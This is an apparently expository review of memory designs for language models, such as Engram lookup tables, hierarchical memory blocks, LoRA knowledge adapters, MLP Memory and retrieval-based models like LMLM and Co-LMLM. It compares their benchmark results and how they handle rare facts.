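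Splitting the spare parameters between experts and the table gave the best results at both model sizes, with 20 to 25 per cent in the table. In the larger model, the loss fell from 1.7248 with experts alone to 1.7109 near the best split. This drop of about 0.014 nats typically means the model gives the correct next token about 1.4 per cent more probability. With around 60 per cent of the spare parameters in the table, the model did about as well as with no table. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a table can't replace the computation that experts perform.

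Liu and colleagues reached similar conclusions with a simpler design, which has no gate and averages the rows into each token's vector before the first layer. They trained models of several sizes on 300 billion tokens and compared each with a mixture-of-experts model of the same total size. The table lost its advantage once it held about half of all the parameters. Spare parameters made up about 90 per cent of the total in Cheng and colleagues' models, so their break-even point works out at a similar share, roughly 54 per cent of the total, despite the different design.

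They also found that adding a table was worthwhile only when the model already had many experts. A model with few experts gained more from additional experts than from a table. Wider models, which use longer vectors, could make use of larger tables.

Small engineering choices mattered as well. In an early version, the first attention layer's output was about ten times as large as the signal from the table and drowned it out. Amplifying that signal lowered the loss by 0.02, more than Cheng and colleagues gained by dividing the parameters well, though the models were different and the two figures aren't strictly comparable. A table that fails in one experiment may therefore have been badly connected to the rest of the model.

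Cheng and colleagues also added tables of up to 13 billion parameters to a model of about 3 billion without removing any experts. The loss fell steadily as the table grew. This shows that a bigger table is useful when storage is cheap, but it is weaker evidence for the design itself, because the models with larger tables also had more parameters in total.

### The matched comparison at 27 billion parameters

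The main test of Engram compares two models that each have 26.7 billion parameters, 3.8 billion of them active for each token. Cheng and colleagues trained both on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order. The ordinary model had 72 experts to choose from in each layer. The Engram model had 55 and used the saved parameters for a lookup table of 5.7 billion parameters, which it read at layers 2 and 15. A third model kept the 55 experts but had a lookup table of 18.5 billion parameters, so it was larger overall. The table below gives some of the scores, on a scale from 0 to 100.

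| Benchmark | What it tests | No table (26.7B) | Engram (26.7B) | Larger Engram (39.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | General trivia | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA | Facts about people and things, many of them obscure | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| MMLU | A broad multiple-choice exam | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH | Difficult reasoning tasks | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 70.1 | 73.8 | 76.4 |
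| DROP | Reasoning about a passage | 55.7 | 59.0 | 60.7 |
| GSM8K | Mathematical word problems | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| HumanEval | Writing code | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

The paper's abstract gives the gain on MMLU as 3.4 points, but the scores differ by 3.0. The 3.4 figure matches the gain on MMLU-Redux, a re-checked version of the same exam.

Engram beat the ordinary model on every benchmark in the matched comparison, which is good evidence that a model can use some of its parameters better in a table than in experts. The individual gains are less certain because each design had only one training run at this size. On HumanEval, for instance, the larger Engram model lost most of the smaller one's gain. Cheng and colleagues attribute such setbacks to too little training for a table of that size.

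The design is meant to store knowledge, so it is surprising that reasoning improved more than trivia. The gain was 5.0 points on BBH, which tests reasoning, and 1.9 on trivia. On PopQA, the benchmark with the most long-tail facts, the gain was only 0.2, which is too small to count as an improvement.

### Why rare facts barely improved

The PopQA scores follow total parameter count more closely than design. An ordinary dense model with 4.1 billion parameters, which Cheng and colleagues trained on the same text, scored 15.1. The two models with 26.7 billion parameters scored 19.2 and 19.4, and the one with 39.5 billion scored 21.2. Four models are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits Houliston and colleagues' counting argument, which also applies to tables.

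Given Allen-Zhu and Li's findings on rare facts, the training text probably mattered too. Its 262 billion tokens may mention an obscure novelist only a few times, which would give the table's rows little training on facts about that novelist.

Evidence from a much larger model counts against another possibility, that Engram's table holds mainly common phrases and so contributes little to rare facts. DeepSeek later built an Engram table of 196 billion parameters into *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), and Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, examined how that model uses it. In the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", one of the model's gates was only 0.035 at the word "The" but between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens that make up "Pianoplayers".

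The same pattern held over 4,000 PopQA questions. Chen and colleagues estimated the importance of each lookup from the gate and the size of the row's contents. For pairs of tokens in the first of the two tables, they compared rows with how often an ordinary sample of text used them:

| How often the sample used the row | Share of lookups | Share of importance |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 times | 32% | 3.8% |
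| Never | 14% | 23% |

They also compressed the table to about 1 bit per number, which makes every row less precise. Accuracy fell by 6.2 points on questions about the least popular quarter of subjects and by 1.5 points on the most popular quarter. The model therefore relies heavily on the table for rare facts. When Cheng and colleagues switched off the table in their own 27-billion-parameter model, its factual accuracy collapsed.

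These findings are compatible with the flat PopQA score. A model with a table may store its rare facts there, while an ordinary model of the same size stores about as many in its experts. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash answered about 52 per cent of PopQA questions correctly, but it had 748 billion parameters in total and trained on 45 trillion tokens, and nobody has published a version without the table for comparison.

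Lin found the opposite tendency in the small model, where the gate favoured common phrases. That preference was shrinking when training ended, and DeepSeek trained its model on about 550,000 times as much text. Lin also found that the gate opened widest where the model predicted worst, and took this as a sign that the gate was misdirected. But the gate should open for difficult words if memory helps most there. Settling this would require measuring the loss on those same words with the table switched off.

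### Whether the table frees the early layers

Cheng and colleagues attribute the gains in reasoning to the work the table saves, and they offer several pieces of evidence for this. If the model can look up "Princess of Wales" at layer 2, it doesn't need six layers to assemble the meaning, which leaves more layers for reasoning.

One test converted the vector at each layer into a prediction of the next token and compared it with the model's final prediction. The Engram models came close to their final predictions in earlier layers than the ordinary model. This fits the explanation that the table frees layers for reasoning, but a table that only added likely next words to the hidden state would have the same effect without freeing any layers.

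Another test used a standard similarity measure to compare the patterns of vectors in the two 27-billion-parameter models. Layer 5 of the Engram model was most similar to roughly layer 12 of the ordinary one. The comparison used only the last token of each named entity, where the gate tends to open, so this difference in depth may be smaller elsewhere.

They also tried a single table at different layers of a smaller, 12-layer model. It worked best at layer 2, with a loss of 1.770, compared with 1.808 for the model with no table. The benefit shrank as they moved the table deeper. Layer 1 was slightly worse than layer 2, presumably because the gate needs context from at least one round of attention. These results support the idea that early layers use some of their computation to recognise phrases.

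The most striking evidence comes from long documents. If the table handles neighbouring words, attention should have more capacity for distant ones. To make the comparison fair, Cheng and colleagues used an earlier version of the Engram model, whose loss matched that of the ordinary model, and trained both further on long texts. The Engram model then scored 97.0 at finding several facts hidden in a document, compared with 84.2 for the ordinary model. At following a chain of variables through a long text, it scored 87.2, compared with 77.0.

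None of these experiments directly shows that the freed layers caused the gain on BBH. A stronger test would give the ordinary model extra layers and see whether its scores rose on the same benchmarks. Liu and colleagues found that their table helped deeper models less, which fits this explanation because a deep model has more layers to spare. But their table acts only at the input, so the benefit might also have shrunk because its signal fades on the way through a deep network.

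### What happens when training text repeats

The separation between phrases also has a drawback. In *Forking*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) report a fault that appeared while an AI agent was searching for better designs of a small language model. The agent had added tables for pairs and triples of tokens. Loss on the training text and on new text fell together during the first pass through the data. On later passes, the training loss kept falling, but the loss on new text stopped improving or rose. The gap between the two losses jumped at the start of each later pass. Yu and colleagues reproduced the fault in a 12-layer model with Engram.

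They trace the problem to rare phrases. Suppose a phrase occurs once in the training text, followed by the word "castle". Each repetition of the text makes "castle" more probable after that phrase and every other word less probable. If the phrase is followed by "garden" in new text, the model's prediction will be worse than before. In an ordinary model, training on related phrases keeps the alternatives from becoming too improbable. A table stores separate numbers for each phrase, which training on other phrases hardly changes, so the error goes uncorrected.

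An experiment by Yu and colleagues supports this account. From the second pass onward, they stopped training the model's predictions after a random 2 per cent of three-token phrases. During the second pass, the gap grew by 0.007 nats for those phrases and by almost exactly 1 nat for a similar group that stayed in training. The growth at a phrase therefore depended almost entirely on training at that phrase. In contrast, a model without tables kept learning about the excluded phrases from training on the others, and the probability it gave to their known continuations rose from 0.22 to 0.39 over the later passes.

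This is some of the clearest evidence that a lookup table localises learning, and it shows that less interference can also mean less generalisation. It also fits Lin's suggestion about collisions, because Yu and colleagues found that very crowded tables reduced the gap.

The fault may be mild in normal pretraining, where a model reads most text once. With 20 times as much text, the gap after three passes was only 0.22 nats. The tables in the experiments also trained 128 times as fast as the rest of the network, compared with 5 times as fast in Cheng and colleagues' work, so the main results may overstate the danger. Later training on small datasets is a greater concern, because developers often repeat them. When Yu and colleagues trained a model for five passes on small datasets, the gap reached 0.92 nats for code and 0.68 for mathematics. Freezing the table reduced these gaps to 0.20 and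 0.16.

Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggest that repeating rare facts helps the model store them, but repetition also makes a table overfit most on rare phrases. Varying the wording might help, but Yu and colleagues tested only repetition of identical text.

### Successors and other tables

Some later designs share more between phrases. *Tensorizing Engram* (2026) reports that adding hash heads to Engram lowers the loss only modestly, while building the vectors for pairs and triples from common components lowers it more consistently. *FactorEngram* (2026) represents each phrase as a mixture of entries from a shared dictionary and gives each entry its own gate, whereas Engram's single gate accepts or rejects all 16 rows together, including any spoiled by a collision. FactorEngram performed better overall than both ordinary transformers and Engram, with the largest gains in retrieving information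 from long texts, but it was tested only on models of up to 1 billion parameters.

Prediction and editing therefore have conflicting requirements. Sharing components helps a model predict phrases it has seldom seen, but *EngramEdit* requires separate entries so that changing one fact doesn't change others.

Engram belongs to a family of tables that a model looks up using the tokens in its input. *NGM* (2026) lists several, including SCONE, which uses a second transformer to produce the vectors for its phrases. The model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next combines hashed phrases with a gate much as Engram does. NGM itself has no table to train. It builds each phrase's vector from token vectors the model already has, so it can't add facts the model never learned.

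### Errors that the benchmarks don't separate

Cheng and colleagues measured loss and accuracy, but not how often the models gave false answers, whether the models' confidence matched their accuracy, or whether a table made them more likely to abstain when they lacked the answer. A model that scores 50.7 on TriviaQA fails to answer 49.3 per cent of the questions correctly, and the score doesn't show how many of those it answered falsely. Nor did anyone check long answers for factual precision, which would come closer to measuring diffuse errors.

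The design gives no strong reason to expect better abstention. Unlike a database search, a hashed lookup always returns a row, even for a phrase that never appeared in training. The gate can shut out a row that doesn't suit the context, but it isn't trained to detect missing knowledge. Lin stored a short fingerprint of the phrase beside each private row, because the index would otherwise have returned a private row for any phrase. Lin used this check only to send phrases that didn't match to the shared table. A model could in principle use such a check to recognise unfamiliar names, though a familiar name wouldn't guarantee that the row held the relevant fact.

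In one example from Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash correctly named Anthony Burgess as the author of *The Pianoplayers* when it used the original table, but named Ellen Gilchrist, another real author, when it used their compressed table.

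## Memory modules attached to a small model

Engram looks up a few rows by exact phrase. Most memory-module designs instead choose a much larger module by the subject of the whole question. The backbone runs with that module attached while it generates the answer, and the rest of the stored knowledge can stay on disk.

### A tree of memory blocks

Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, built such a system at Apple. They first sorted 3.2 billion web documents by topic. An existing model turned each document into a vector of 384 numbers, and a clustering program grouped documents with similar vectors into 16 clusters. The program then split each cluster into 16, and repeated this until it had a tree with four levels of 16, 256, 4,096 and 65,536 clusters. Each cluster can have its own block of weights.

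The system computes a vector for the question and follows the tree downwards, taking the branch with the nearest centre at each level. This needs only 64 comparisons. It then fetches the block for each cluster on the path and adds it to a small model, which Pouransari and colleagues call the anchor. The blocks supply extra neurons for the anchor's feed-forward layers.

If a block at level $l$ has $s_l$ weights, the sizes are

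$$\text{fetched}=\sum_{l=1}^{4}s_l,\qquad \text{bank}=\sum_{l=1}^{4}16^{\,l}s_l$$

For an anchor of 160 million parameters, the main version had blocks of 13.8 million weights at the first level, 3.4 million at the second and 0.86 million at the third, and left the fourth level empty. It therefore fetched about 18 million weights for each question from a bank of 4.6 billion.

During training, each document updates only the blocks on its own path. A third-level block is trained on about one document in 4,096, all on similar subjects. Pouransari and colleagues argue that this protects rare facts from being overwritten, because documents on unrelated subjects no longer change the weights that store those facts.

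The protection is probably incomplete, because overwriting is worst between similar items, such as facts about two people with similar names, and clustering tends to put documents about those people in the same block. The experiments also don't isolate the effect on forgetting. For the same number of weights fetched, blocks from deeper levels raised accuracy more, but deeper levels also have more blocks, so the larger bank could explain the gain.

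### The atomic-number test

To test how well models recall rare facts, Pouransari and colleagues asked them to complete sentences such as "The atomic number of Fermium is" for all 118 elements. They sorted the elements into five groups by how often their names appear in the training text. On the rarest group, an ordinary model with 1.4 billion parameters got 17 per cent right, or about 4 of the 24 elements. With fetched blocks that added about 10 per cent to its size, it got 83 per cent right, or about 20.

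The fetched blocks came from a bank of 21.1 billion weights, and the version with blocks had also trained on twice as much text. A model of this size can score higher than 17 per cent without added memory. Llama 3.2, with 1 billion parameters, got 96.6 per cent of all the atomic numbers right, and adding blocks did not change that score. Its developers had trained it on a different and more carefully tuned mixture of text.

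Blocks did help two smaller models from other developers, raising accuracy from 1.7 to 49.2 per cent for Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) and from 53.4 to 90.4 per cent for Qwen 2.5 (500 million). The researchers froze both models and trained only the blocks, so the improvement must come from the blocks.

### What the comparisons match

Pouransari and colleagues also averaged scores on seven benchmarks that require specific knowledge, including trivia and school science. As a control, they trained a "generic" memory, a single block that the model uses for every question. It is the same size as the fetched blocks.

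| Anchor | Weights fetched | Weights in bank | No memory | Generic memory | Fetched blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 18M | 4.6B | 34.1 | 35.7 | 40.3 |
| 410M | 50M | 12.7B | 40.9 | 41.8 | 45.9 |
| 1.4B | 153M | 21.1B | 49.7 | 51.3 | 54.9 |

The versions with generic memory and fetched blocks have the same number of active parameters. For the smallest model, extra parameters and training account for 1.6 points of the 6.2-point gain, and choosing blocks by subject accounts for the other 4.6. Pouransari and colleagues also trained a plain 410-million-parameter model on as much text as the version with blocks, and it scored only 41.1. These results are good evidence that fetching by subject helps when the number of active parameters is fixed.

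In each of these comparisons, the models store different numbers of parameters. The 410-million-parameter anchor and its bank together hold about 13 billion weights, nine times as many as the plain 1.4-billion-parameter model, yet they score 3.8 points lower. The design therefore uses less computation and fast memory, which are scarce on a phone, but needs more storage. The results are not evidence that a block stores a fact more efficiently than a backbone does.

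The team also compared blocks with document retrieval, using the same method to match questions to text. This test gave the models no worked examples, so the scores are lower. The 410-million-parameter model scored 38.5 with no help, 38.1 with a document from the training data in its prompt, and 41.6 with a Wikipedia article. It scored 44.5 with blocks and 45.7 with both blocks and a Wikipedia article.

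The combined score suggests that the two methods partly cover different questions. The comparison between them is less fair, because the models that read documents had seen half as much training text as those with blocks. They also received only one document per question and had not been trained to follow instructions. Pouransari and colleagues acknowledge that a more sophisticated retrieval system is possible.

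### Adapters as knowledge modules

Low-rank adapters are a cheaper way to build modules, because developers can train one for each document or subject without retraining anything else. An adapter leaves a weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million entries. At rank 4, $B$ has four columns and $A$ has four rows, so the adapter has only 32,768 entries.

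In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how well adapters store facts by training them on an invented phone book and on false statements that contradict what the model had learned, such as Paris being in Italy. Higher-rank adapters stored more, but each rank had a limit beyond which accuracy fell sharply. Low ranks, such as 4, stored the most per parameter.

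That suggests using many small adapters. Back and colleagues divided a phone book of 64,000 tokens among eight adapters of rank 4 and compared them with a single adapter of rank 32, which has as many parameters as the eight combined. The single adapter was overloaded, while the eight small ones stayed accurate. But the researchers told the system which adapter held each number. If each small adapter received as many training steps as the large one, as the set-up implies, it was trained on each phone number about eight times as often.

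The advantage disappeared when the system had to choose which adapter to use. In another test, each adapter stored the introduction to one of 15 research papers, and a router picked the adapter whose paper best matched the question. This setup did worse than a single adapter trained on all 15 papers.

One remedy is to fetch several likely adapters and merge them. Adding three together makes the change to the model three times too strong, and performance collapsed when Back and colleagues tried it. Averaging gives

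$$\Delta W=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}B_iA_i$$

which cuts the right adapter's contribution to a third and mixes in two others. Merging therefore brings back the interference that separate modules were meant to prevent. The most robust method discarded small changes and changes that pulled a weight in the less favoured direction. It brought the system back to roughly the level of the single adapter. But even when every merged adapter was relevant to the test questions, performance fell steadily as their number rose from one to five.

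Back and colleagues then tried longer texts from NarrativeQA and QuALITY, with a separate adapter for each chunk. NarrativeQA has questions about whole stories, and answers are scored by how much their wording overlaps with reference answers. QuALITY has multiple-choice questions about articles.

| Set-up | NarrativeQA, Llama 3.1 8B | NarrativeQA, Qwen3 8B | QuALITY, Llama 3.1 8B | QuALITY, Qwen3 8B |
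|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 13.1 | 16.4 | 32.0 | 26.1 |
| One adapter for the whole text | 27.1 | 25.8 | 42.4 | 44.1 |
| Best-matching chunk adapter | 20.0 | 19.1 | 37.8 | 39.5 |
| Three chunk adapters merged | 22.4 | 21.2 | 42.4 | 46.3 |
| Whole text in the prompt | 33.8 | 35.2 | 70.2 | 72.9 |
| Whole text plus three adapters | 38.8 | 37.2 | 69.2 | 76.3 |

Chunk adapters did worst on stories, where an answer may depend on events in several chunks. On both tests, putting the text in the prompt worked far better than using any adapter alone, though adding merged adapters as well usually improved results slightly. Back and colleagues conclude that real systems with many adapters are "dominated by routing and merging errors", and recommend using adapters alongside documents, not in place of them.

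### Choosing the wrong module

A system that fetches memory modules can load the wrong ones, unlike an ordinary model, which always runs all of its weights. Pouransari and colleagues tested the effect of this error by deliberately loading wrong blocks into their largest model. With the right blocks, the model gave fermium's atomic number as 100 and added correct details about its discovery. With a wrong third-level block, it still answered 100 but then gave a wrong atomic weight. With wrong blocks at every level, it answered 92, which is uranium's atomic number.

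The error in the middle case has an identifiable source, which a log of the fetched blocks would help someone find. It still looks like a diffuse error, because the main answer is right and a detail beside it is wrong. The model can make this kind of error even with the right blocks. Given the correct blocks for *Panthera pardus*, it identified the leopard but called it the largest of the four big cats, although lions and tigers are larger.

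In a larger test, Pouransari and colleagues measured the effect of using a memory block close to the right one in the tree. They gave the 160-million-parameter model a bank with blocks only at the fourth level, and averaged its accuracy over the right block and its 15 neighbours. On easy school science questions, the model scored 55.5 per cent without memory, 60.9 with the right block and 55.8 on this average. The average for the 15 neighbours alone is about 55.5, the same as with no memory. The test provides less evidence about the effect of using more distant blocks, or about open questions where a model can invent an answer.

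How often such mistakes happen in normal use is unknown. Pouransari and colleagues caused the errors deliberately and don't report how often they occur naturally. Back and colleagues report how much poor routing lowered scores, but not how often the router chose wrongly. They compared four routers, including one from *LoRA-Augmented Generation (LAG) for Knowledge-Intensive Language Tasks* (2025), which makes a quick first selection from a large library of adapters and can keep more candidates in case it ranks them poorly. No router was consistently best. When the routers chose a single adapter, scores ranged from 18.3 to 21.9 on NarrativeQA and from 33.7 to 37.8 on QuALITY, all below the score for one adapter trained on the whole text.

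Even defining a mistake is difficult with Apple's tree, because the cluster nearest to a question need not be the one whose documents contain the answer. For example, a history of nuclear testing might mention fermium's atomic number, but training would store that mention in a different part of the tree from the contents of a chemistry page.

Routing can also fail when the library lacks the right module. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (2026) reports that methods which select one adapter "collapse" when no adapter matches the task. Those adapters held skills rather than facts, but Apple's tree has a similar weakness. Like Engram's lookup, its search always returns something, because every question has a nearest centre even if no document covers its subject.

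A router may underuse a good memory. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) describes a system that gained 7.87 to 8.86 points on question answering when it applied a store of explicit knowledge separately from the router. When the router controlled the same store, the gain was only 0.75 to 1.23 points. The router had trained while the store was empty or nearly empty, and had learned to give the store little weight.

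### A memory that is always on

Wei, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MLP Memory*, avoided having to choose a module by using the same one for every question. Their module is a network of 1 billion parameters that imitates a search engine. They first ran a language model over Wikipedia and saved its internal vector at each position, together with the token that came next. For any new vector, a search can then find the most similar saved ones and use their next tokens to make a prediction. The search is slow, and its index takes about 40 terabytes for 5 billion tokens.

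They therefore trained the memory to produce the search's prediction directly from the vector. It takes up about 4 gigabytes and needs no index once trained. At each token, the system mixes the memory's prediction with the language model's:

$$p(y)=\lambda\,p_{\text{mem}}(y)+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(y)$$

In a passage about the Korean War, the language model gave the surname of General Joseph S. Bradley a probability of 0.01, and the memory gave it 0.75. With $\lambda$ at 0.4, the mixture would give it about 0.31. But $\lambda$ is the same for every token in a task, so the memory also affects words that the language model predicts better. In another passage, for example, the language model gave "in" a probability of 0.65 and the memory gave it 0.44.

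Across five question-answering benchmarks, the memory raised the average score from 32.1 to 36.1 for Mistral-7B and from 32.8 to 35.4 for Llama 2. An adapter with the same number of added parameters, trained on the same Wikipedia text, scored 32.3 and 31.3. Document retrieval averaged 33.4 and 32.9, but it scored higher than the memory on some individual tests. With Mistral, for example, it scored 29.8 on questions that require combining information from several documents, compared with 24.1 for the memory.

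Wei and colleagues also report reducing hallucinations by up to 10 points, but they used HaluEval, which measures how well a model spots false content in text it is given. It doesn't count the false statements a model makes in its own answers. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because the main results list 66.9 for dialogue and 64.1 for question answering, while an appendix swaps the two figures.

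The same group later trained much larger memories on 300 billion tokens. *Memory Decoder at Scale* (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares systems with the same total number of stored parameters, which the Apple study did not do. A model and a memory with 1.4 billion parameters each averaged 34.4 over 17 benchmarks, compared with 33.9 for a plain model of 2.8 billion. On PopQA, the model with the memory scored 11.9 and the plain model 11.5. As with Engram, a separate memory hardly improved recall of rare facts when total size was equal. The memory had also been trained on search results built with a model of 6.9 billion parameters, an advantage the plain model lacked.

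In their main result, a model of 410 million parameters paired with a memory of 6.9 billion scored 37.3, about the same as a plain model of 12 billion. But the memory is itself a complete transformer, and the researchers initialised it from a language model that scores 36.3 on its own. It is therefore doubtful that the small model does the reasoning and the memory only stores information.

In the three pairings of a model with a memory of equal size, the memory raised scores on HaluEval by 1.2 to 4.1 points. It lowered scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, by 0.2 to 0.7 points. Wei and colleagues trained these memories to imitate how the text continues, including any misconceptions in it.

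## Facts kept in an outside store, tested in pretraining

MLP Memory and its successors imitate a search through saved text with an additional set of weights, which nobody can read. Another line of work keeps the search and the text. It first added an outside store to models that were already trained, and has since moved towards training models from the start to depend on one.

### Early models that searched while they predicted

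The search that MLP Memory imitates comes from kNN-LM, a system that Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) described in *Generalization through Memorization*. Among the vectors saved from a body of text, it finds the 1,024 nearest to the current vector $h$ and lets the tokens that followed them vote:

$$p_{\text{kNN}}(y)\;\propto\sum_{i\,:\,v_i=y} e^{-d(k_i,\,h)}$$

Here $k_i$ is a saved vector, $v_i$ is the token that followed it, and $d$ is the squared distance, so closer neighbours count for more. As in MLP Memory, a fixed weight mixes the neighbours' prediction with the model's own. On Wikipedia text, a weight of 0.25 on the neighbours' prediction worked best.

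Searching the text that the model had already trained on lowered its perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so this is a drop of about 0.15 nats. In a second experiment, a model trained on 100 million tokens had a perplexity of 19.59, which fell to 13.73 when it could search 3 billion tokens. A model of the same size trained on all 3 billion, with no search, reached only 15.17. Khandelwal and colleagues looked through the cases where the search helped most and found mainly facts, names and near-duplicate sentences.

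The stored facts don't explain all of the benefit. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) recovered 55 per cent of it without any search, by combining predictions from two internal vectors of the same model. An approximate search also generalised better than an exact one, which suggests that the benefit doesn't come only from finding the right fact.

RETRO (Borgeaud et al., 2022) brought the search into pretraining. It retrieves chunks of similar text and processes them through additional attention while it predicts. But RETRO and kNN-LM still learn to predict every fact in their training text, so the facts end up in the weights as well as the store.

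### Training a model not to memorise

In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) pretrained language models without rewarding them for memorising facts. They call such a model a limited memory language model (LMLM) and first described it in a May 2025 preprint.

Before training, an annotating model turns facts in Wikipedia into database lookups. Each lookup has a name, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birth date, and August 15, 1769. In the annotated text, "Napoleon was born on" is followed by a query for his birth date, then the value the database would return, and then the date as written in the article. GPT-4o annotated a small sample, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on that sample annotated the rest. This produced a database of 54.6 million entries.

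The training loss then skips the returned values:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_t m_t\,\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t}),\qquad m_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } x_t \text{ is part of a returned value}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The date appears twice in the annotated sentence. The first occurrence is the value returned by the lookup, and it is excluded from the training loss. The second is included in the loss, but the model can copy it from a few tokens earlier. Training therefore never rewards the model for storing Napoleon's birthday in its weights, only for looking it up at the right moment. Facts that the annotator misses still enter the weights in the usual way.

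Zhao and colleagues compared models with 382 million parameters trained on the same articles with and without lookups. With lookups, accuracy on PopQA questions about obscure subjects rose from 22.7 to 50.8 per cent. FactScore, which measures the share of individual claims in a biography that a trusted source supports, rose from 14.0 to 31.9. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters scored 29.2 on PopQA and 34.0 on FactScore.

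They also varied how many facts they moved out of the weights, starting with those that were hardest for an ordinary model to learn. In a model with 176 million parameters, FactScore was 10.1 with no lookups, 26.1 with half of them and 30.6 with all of them. The hardest half, which tended to be rare or very specific facts, accounted for more than three-quarters of the gain. This suggests that a model could keep common facts in its weights with little loss of accuracy.

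Because of the lookups, training took about 1.7 times as much computation, and the finished model took 2.2 times as long to generate each token.

### Why a failed lookup can be noticed

An ordinary model, Engram and Apple's tree of memory blocks all produce output even when they lack the fact. An LMLM writes its query as a separate step, and a program outside the model determines whether anything in the database matches.

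The program converts the query into a vector and compares it with the stored entries, so a query for "Napoleon, Birthday" can match the entry "Napoleon, Birth Date". If no entry has a cosine similarity of at least 0.6, the program returns "unknown". A developer could log that event, warn the reader or stop the answer.

Zhao and colleagues built the detector but did not train the model to do anything sensible with "unknown", so it keeps writing. The threshold also detects a failure only when the database has nothing similar. Of the 50 lookups they inspected by hand, 64 per cent were exact matches and 10 per cent failed because the entry was missing. In most of the others, the name or relation was ambiguous or the sentence gave too little context for a good query. In such cases the program may find an entry that is similar but wrong.

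In its biography of the Japanese footballer Ko Itakura, the 382-million-parameter model looked up his birthplace and date of birth and reported them correctly. Later it looked up the manager under whom Itakura became a regular player. The database returned "Japan national team", but the model wrote "Shinji Ono". The program recorded no failure because the match had passed the threshold, but anyone who reads the log can see that the returned value and the text disagree. The ordinary model of the same size left no such record when it described Ko Itakura as an album by the singer Koda Kumi.

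### One sentence through Co-LMLM

Entries made of a name, a relation and a value work well for birthdays but badly for phrases such as "an avant garde artist of post-war Poland". The model also has to word each query in a way the database will recognise. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which the Cornell group released in July 2026, removes both restrictions by storing any short piece of text and using a vector as the query.

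For example, the system processes the opening of a Wikipedia article, "Stefan Gierowski (21 May 1925 – 14 August 2022) was a Polish painter", as follows.

1. A small model marks the pieces of text worth looking up, including "21 May 1925".
2. Another small model writes a question for each piece, such as "When was Stefan Gierowski born?", and a reworded answer, "May 21, 1925". The question should not use anything from later in the article, because the language model will not have read that far.
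3. The training copy has an opening marker before the date, then the reworded answer, a closing marker, and the date as the article gives it. The different wording teaches the model to use answers that don't match its sentence exactly.
4. During training, the loss skips the reworded answer and the closing marker. It does count the opening marker, so the model learns when to ask.
5. After training, the model reads the whole of Wikipedia once more. At each opening marker, a program saves the model's final internal vector together with the exact text of the fact and a link to its source.

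Suppose the finished model is writing about Polish art and, after the words "Gierowski was born on", produces an opening marker. The program takes the model's vector at that marker, finds the most similar saved vector, and inserts the text stored with it, "21 May 1925". The model then writes the date itself. If no saved vector has a similarity of at least 0.7, the model continues using only its weights.

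This works only if the vector at the marker represents what the model needs to know. A contrastive loss trains it to do so. Let $f_i$ be the vector at the marker for fact $i$, and let $q_i$ be the vector that the same model produces after reading the question for that fact. Both have length 1. The loss for fact $i$ is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(f_i\cdot q_i/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(f_i\cdot q_k/\tau)}$$

where the sum runs over all the questions in the current batch and $\tau$ is 0.07. The loss is small when $f_i$ is much closer to its own question than to any other. With this $\tau$, a lead of 0.2 in cosine similarity makes the right question about 17 times as probable as a rival. Feldman and colleagues average this with the same loss in the opposite direction, from question to fact, and add a quarter of the result to the next-token loss.

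The system needs the questions only during training. Two passages that state Gierowski's birthday in different words should lead to much the same question, so training moves their vectors closer together. This lets the system use a new sentence to retrieve an older one that states the same fact.

Looking up facts with a vector is also quicker and more accurate than with a written question. Feldman and colleagues built a version that writes a question, typically about 13 tokens long, before each lookup. Forming the written question took 28.6 milliseconds, compared with 2.2 for the vector. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 deliberately difficult factual questions, the version with written questions scored 7.5 and the one with vectors scored 21.7.

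Feldman and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to check 790 of the annotations and found that about 76 per cent were right in every respect. The annotators missed only 19 of 723 facts. Some of the faulty questions revealed facts from later in the article, which allows the model to store those facts in its weights.

### The comparison at 360 million parameters

Feldman and colleagues trained three models with 360 million parameters on Wikipedia to measure the effect of the store: an ordinary model, a rebuilt and improved version of the earlier LMLM, and Co-LMLM.

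| Test | What it measures | Ordinary model | LMLM | Co-LMLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | General trivia | 7.5 | 15.6 | 31.4 |
| PopQA | Questions about obscure subjects | 16.2 | 26.6 | 46.5 |
| SimpleQA Verified | Difficult factual questions | 0.3 | 5.6 | 21.2 |
| FactScore | Share of claims in biographies that a source supports | 10.0 | 22.9 | 34.2 |
| T-REx | Completing a factual statement | 46.3 | 47.4 | 47.4 |

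Co-LMLM's store came from the same Wikipedia text that the ordinary model trained on, so Co-LMLM had no extra source of facts. The store has about 240 million entries, and at 240 bytes per compressed vector, the vectors alone take up roughly 58 gigabytes, about 80 times the size of the model. The comparison is therefore matched for training text and backbone, but not for total storage.

The ordinary model also had little chance to memorise facts, which an outside store needs to record only once. Its training run was long enough to cover Wikipedia about 17 times, while Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed 1,000 exposures to each fact to store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter.

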